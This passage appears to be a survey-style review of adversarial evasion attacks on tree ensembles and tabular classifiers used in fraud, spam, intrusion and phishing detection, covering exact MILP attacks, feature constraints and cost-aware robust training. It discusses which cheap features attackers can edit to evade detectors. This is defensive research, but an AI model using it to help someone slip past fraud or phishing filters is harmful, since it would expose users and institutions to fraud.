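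In the four-box tree from earlier, the attacker can reach box B by raising $x_2$ by 0.35, or box D by raising both features by 0.2. B is closer under L1, at 0.35 versus 0.4. If raising $x_2$ is twice as hard as raising $x_1$, the weighted distance is 0.7 to B and 0.6 to D, so the best attack switches to D.

A rule that links two features can leave a whole region with no valid inputs. Suppose $x_1$ counts a borrower's accounts and $x_2$ counts the open ones, on the same scale, so $x_2$ cannot exceed $x_1$. Region B requires $x_2$ above 0.55 and $x_1$ at most 0.5, so it contains no valid input. Clipping can also break such a rule. If a tree's only test is whether $x_2$ is above 0.4, clipping moves the input (0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.4), where $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. A linear program finds the closest valid point on the threshold, (0.4, 0.4).

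Whole-number features are easy to handle in a box if no rule links them, because the attacker can pick the nearest whole number in each feature's range. In a Voronoi cell or the leaf of an oblique tree, rounding the closest point may move it outside the region.

For card types, a linear program may return a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard. Kantchelian and colleagues show how their MILP for tree ensembles can prevent this with one equation. The program already has a variable $p_i$ that equals 1 when feature i is off, so exactly one of K features is on if

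$$p_1+p_2+\dots+p_K=K-1.$$

Ratios do not fit either kind of program, because the valid points do not form a convex set. For example, one connection might send 100 bytes in 1 second, a rate of 100 bytes per second, and another might send 100 bytes in 2 seconds, a rate of 50. Their midpoint has 100 bytes, 1.5 seconds and a rate of 75, but the true rate would be about 67. Loan instalments cause the same difficulty when the interest rate or term can change. If both are fixed, the instalment is a constant multiple of the loan, which is a linear rule. If an attacker has only a few rates and terms to choose from, they could solve a separate program for each combination.

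An evaluator can leave out a rule that does not fit, and the minimum will still be a lower bound on what a real attacker needs. It may not be an upper bound, though, because the point the search returns may match no real object. Adding a rule that real attackers can break instead invalidates the lower bound.

### Building the rules into the attack

Some evaluations ignore the rules during the attack and discard invalid results afterwards. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, compared this with enforcing the rules during the attack. They ran a gradient attack on a neural network that predicts loan defaults, with the same limit on changes each time, and counted the valid records whose predicted label changed.

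Discarding invalid records afterwards left an average of 3.7 successes over three runs. Recalculating the instalment after every step of the attack raised the average to 2,071, and also freezing the features that borrowers cannot control raised it to 2,832.

The second increase was possible because the attack was not exact, since taking options away from an exact attack can never increase its successes. The reported rates imply that the attack changed about 2,800 predictions whether or not features were frozen, but that over a quarter of those records broke some rule when nothing was frozen. Freezing features mostly stopped the attack from producing invalid records. On a dataset of online payments, freezing cut the successes from 93.7 to 4.3, as one would expect.

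Zeng and colleagues tested XGBoost only with black-box attacks that did not enforce the rules. On the payments data, it ranked last of three models under Square Attack before invalid records were filtered out and first afterwards. The later ranking is weak evidence of robustness, because only 3 per cent of XGBoost's altered records were valid and filtering removed the rest. An exact MILP attack on XGBoost could enforce the card-type rules directly and measure its robustness better.

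### Training for unequal costs

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds attackers' costs into the training of tree ensembles. It extends robust splitting, which chooses tests that still work when an attacker moves training points across the threshold, by giving each feature separate limits for increases and decreases. An expert rates the cost of changing a feature in each direction as negligible, low, medium or high, and lower-cost changes get wider limits. For each possible test, the algorithm goes through the training points that could cross the threshold and assigns each to the side that makes the test score worse.

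They first tested the algorithm with equal limits for all features on four standard datasets: breast cancer, RNA sequences, engine misfires (ijcnn1) and the digits 2 and 6. Under the exact MILP attack, fooling their boosted ensembles required L-infinity changes that were, on average, 2.78 times as large as for ordinary ensembles and 1.25 times as large as for ensembles trained with the original robust splitting. For random forests, the factors were 3.52 and 1.7.

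The main test used 25 features to detect spam links on Twitter, with 295,870 training examples and 126,802 test examples. Chen and colleagues trained 19 models with different limits, grouped into four families of cost ratios. They then changed the MILP's objective to minimise the total weighted cost. The table shows results for the first set of weights. Under these weights, a change across a feature's full range costs 1, 2 or 4 if the expert rated the change as negligible, low or medium cost, and high-cost changes are impossible.

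| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Equal limits of 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Equal limits of 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| Equal limits of 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, model M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, model M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |

M2 gives the paper's headline result, a 10.6-fold increase in attack cost. Model size may explain part of this increase, because the ordinary model had 30 trees of depth up to 8 and the others had 150 trees of depth up to 24. An attacker could still evade M2 by moving a negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range, on average.

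The two models with the widest equal limits have higher attack costs than all 19 cost-aware models under all four sets of weights, but they wrongly flagged 7 and 12 per cent of harmless links. Cost-aware training therefore does not give the highest robustness, but it offers a better compromise between robustness and false positives. For instance, M6 beats the model with equal limits of 0.03 on accuracy, false positives and all four attack costs.

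The costs are expert ratings rather than prices. The published attack also has no rules linking the features. For example, it does not enforce the fact that a chain of web redirections cannot pass through more countries than IP addresses.

Later work measures the attacker's gain as well as the attack's cost. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, point out that a fraudster gains far more from a transaction of $2,000 than from one of $200. Their attacker goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost exceeds some margin. They found that a defence can make a model less robust against such attackers if it treats all examples as equally important. Their attack uses a greedy search, but a region's linear program could also include a gain proportional to the transaction amount. *CaFA* (2025) combines costs with rules extracted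 from sample data, but it attacks neural networks.

Rajhans and Khawarev tried a simpler defence, adding examples from Square Attack to XGBoost's training data. This raised their robustness score under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755 on phishing data, but by only 0.075 on network data. They measured these gains only with black-box attacks.

### Exact tests on network traffic

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) ran an exact MILP attack on a random forest and an XGBoost model that detect network intrusions. The attacker could change 42 of 82 features, mostly those describing traffic the attacker's computer sends. The attack kept counts as whole numbers and minimum, average and maximum values in the right order. Zaro set each detector to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless traffic and attacked up to 200 connections per type of intrusion in each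 of five runs.

When the limit let a typical feature roughly double, the solver proved that the forest would still detect at least 99.8 per cent of the attacks and XGBoost 100.0 per cent, after rounding. When it allowed a fivefold change, these minimums fell to 98.8 and 99.3 per cent. By contrast, tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool in Kantchelian and colleagues' tests on digits. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' tests use features the attacker cannot control, but did not check this.

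The MILP's stated rules do not include ratios such as bytes per second. The proofs still hold, because this omission only gives the attacker more freedom, but some of the 55 successful attacks that the solver found may not match any real traffic. The assumption that the other 40 features are fixed is riskier, because the proofs do not cover an attacker who can influence them.

With the smaller limit, a heuristic search left XGBoost detecting 99.7 per cent of the attacks, although the exact search proved that it would detect 100.0 per cent. Both results cannot be right for the same inputs and rules, so the two tests must have differed in some way that Zaro does not explain.

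The proofs also don't cover new kinds of intrusion. When Zaro left one type out of the training data and tested the detectors on it, the forest caught 76.2 per cent of the connections and XGBoost 40.2 per cent, averaged over six types. On a second dataset the averages were higher, at 83.3 and 71.0 per cent, but still well below the detection rates under attack.

### Exact tests on phishing sites

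Tree ensembles did much worse in Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues' *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026). The dataset describes 11,055 websites with 30 features, each marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker can only make features look more legitimate. Changing a superficial feature by one level costs 1, while changing an infrastructure feature, such as domain age, from suspicious to legitimate costs 8.

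Because each feature has only three values, the attack does not need regions. It starts from the original site and always extends the lowest-cost set of edits found so far, so the first set that changes the label has the lowest possible cost, whatever the classifier. On 300 phishing sites that all the models had detected, the median cost was 2 for logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted ensemble. Three features accounted for 78.4 to 97.5 per cent of the edits, depending on the model and the cost schedule.

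With only eight features and the most expensive edits ruled out, 17 to 19 per cent of the sites could not evade the tree ensembles within the budget. The ensembles' accuracy also fell, from about 95–97 per cent to 90 per cent.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that no classifier can do better unless the features or costs change. Their proof doesn't support this, because it assumes that a given share of sites can evade the classifier with one edit of the cheapest kind. A classifier that ignored the features that are cheap to edit might reduce that share, but it would probably be less accurate. The dataset is also old and lacks many features modern detectors use.

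These two studies give exact answers for attackers with realistic limits, which the image benchmarks cannot. But neither built the altered traffic or websites, so neither shows that its successful attacks would work in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues did build working apps, but their method does not find the smallest change.

### Attacks on deployed systems

The research literature does not seem to document a region-based attack on a deployed system, although incident reports elsewhere might. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack on a product in use, but it was a gradient-guided test by researchers.

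This is weak evidence that such attacks never happen, because criminals rarely publish their methods and an email that gets past a filter does not reveal how its sender chose the wording. Access is probably a bigger obstacle, since a region-based attack needs the full model or, for nearest neighbours, the training data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers cannot see inside a deployed intrusion detector, and that these systems are not designed to answer outsiders' queries.

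Attackers can sometimes get this access. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed publicly documented cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It concluded that robust models help most when data theft has made a white-box attack more likely, or when the model runs on users' own devices and a motivated attacker can reverse-engineer it.
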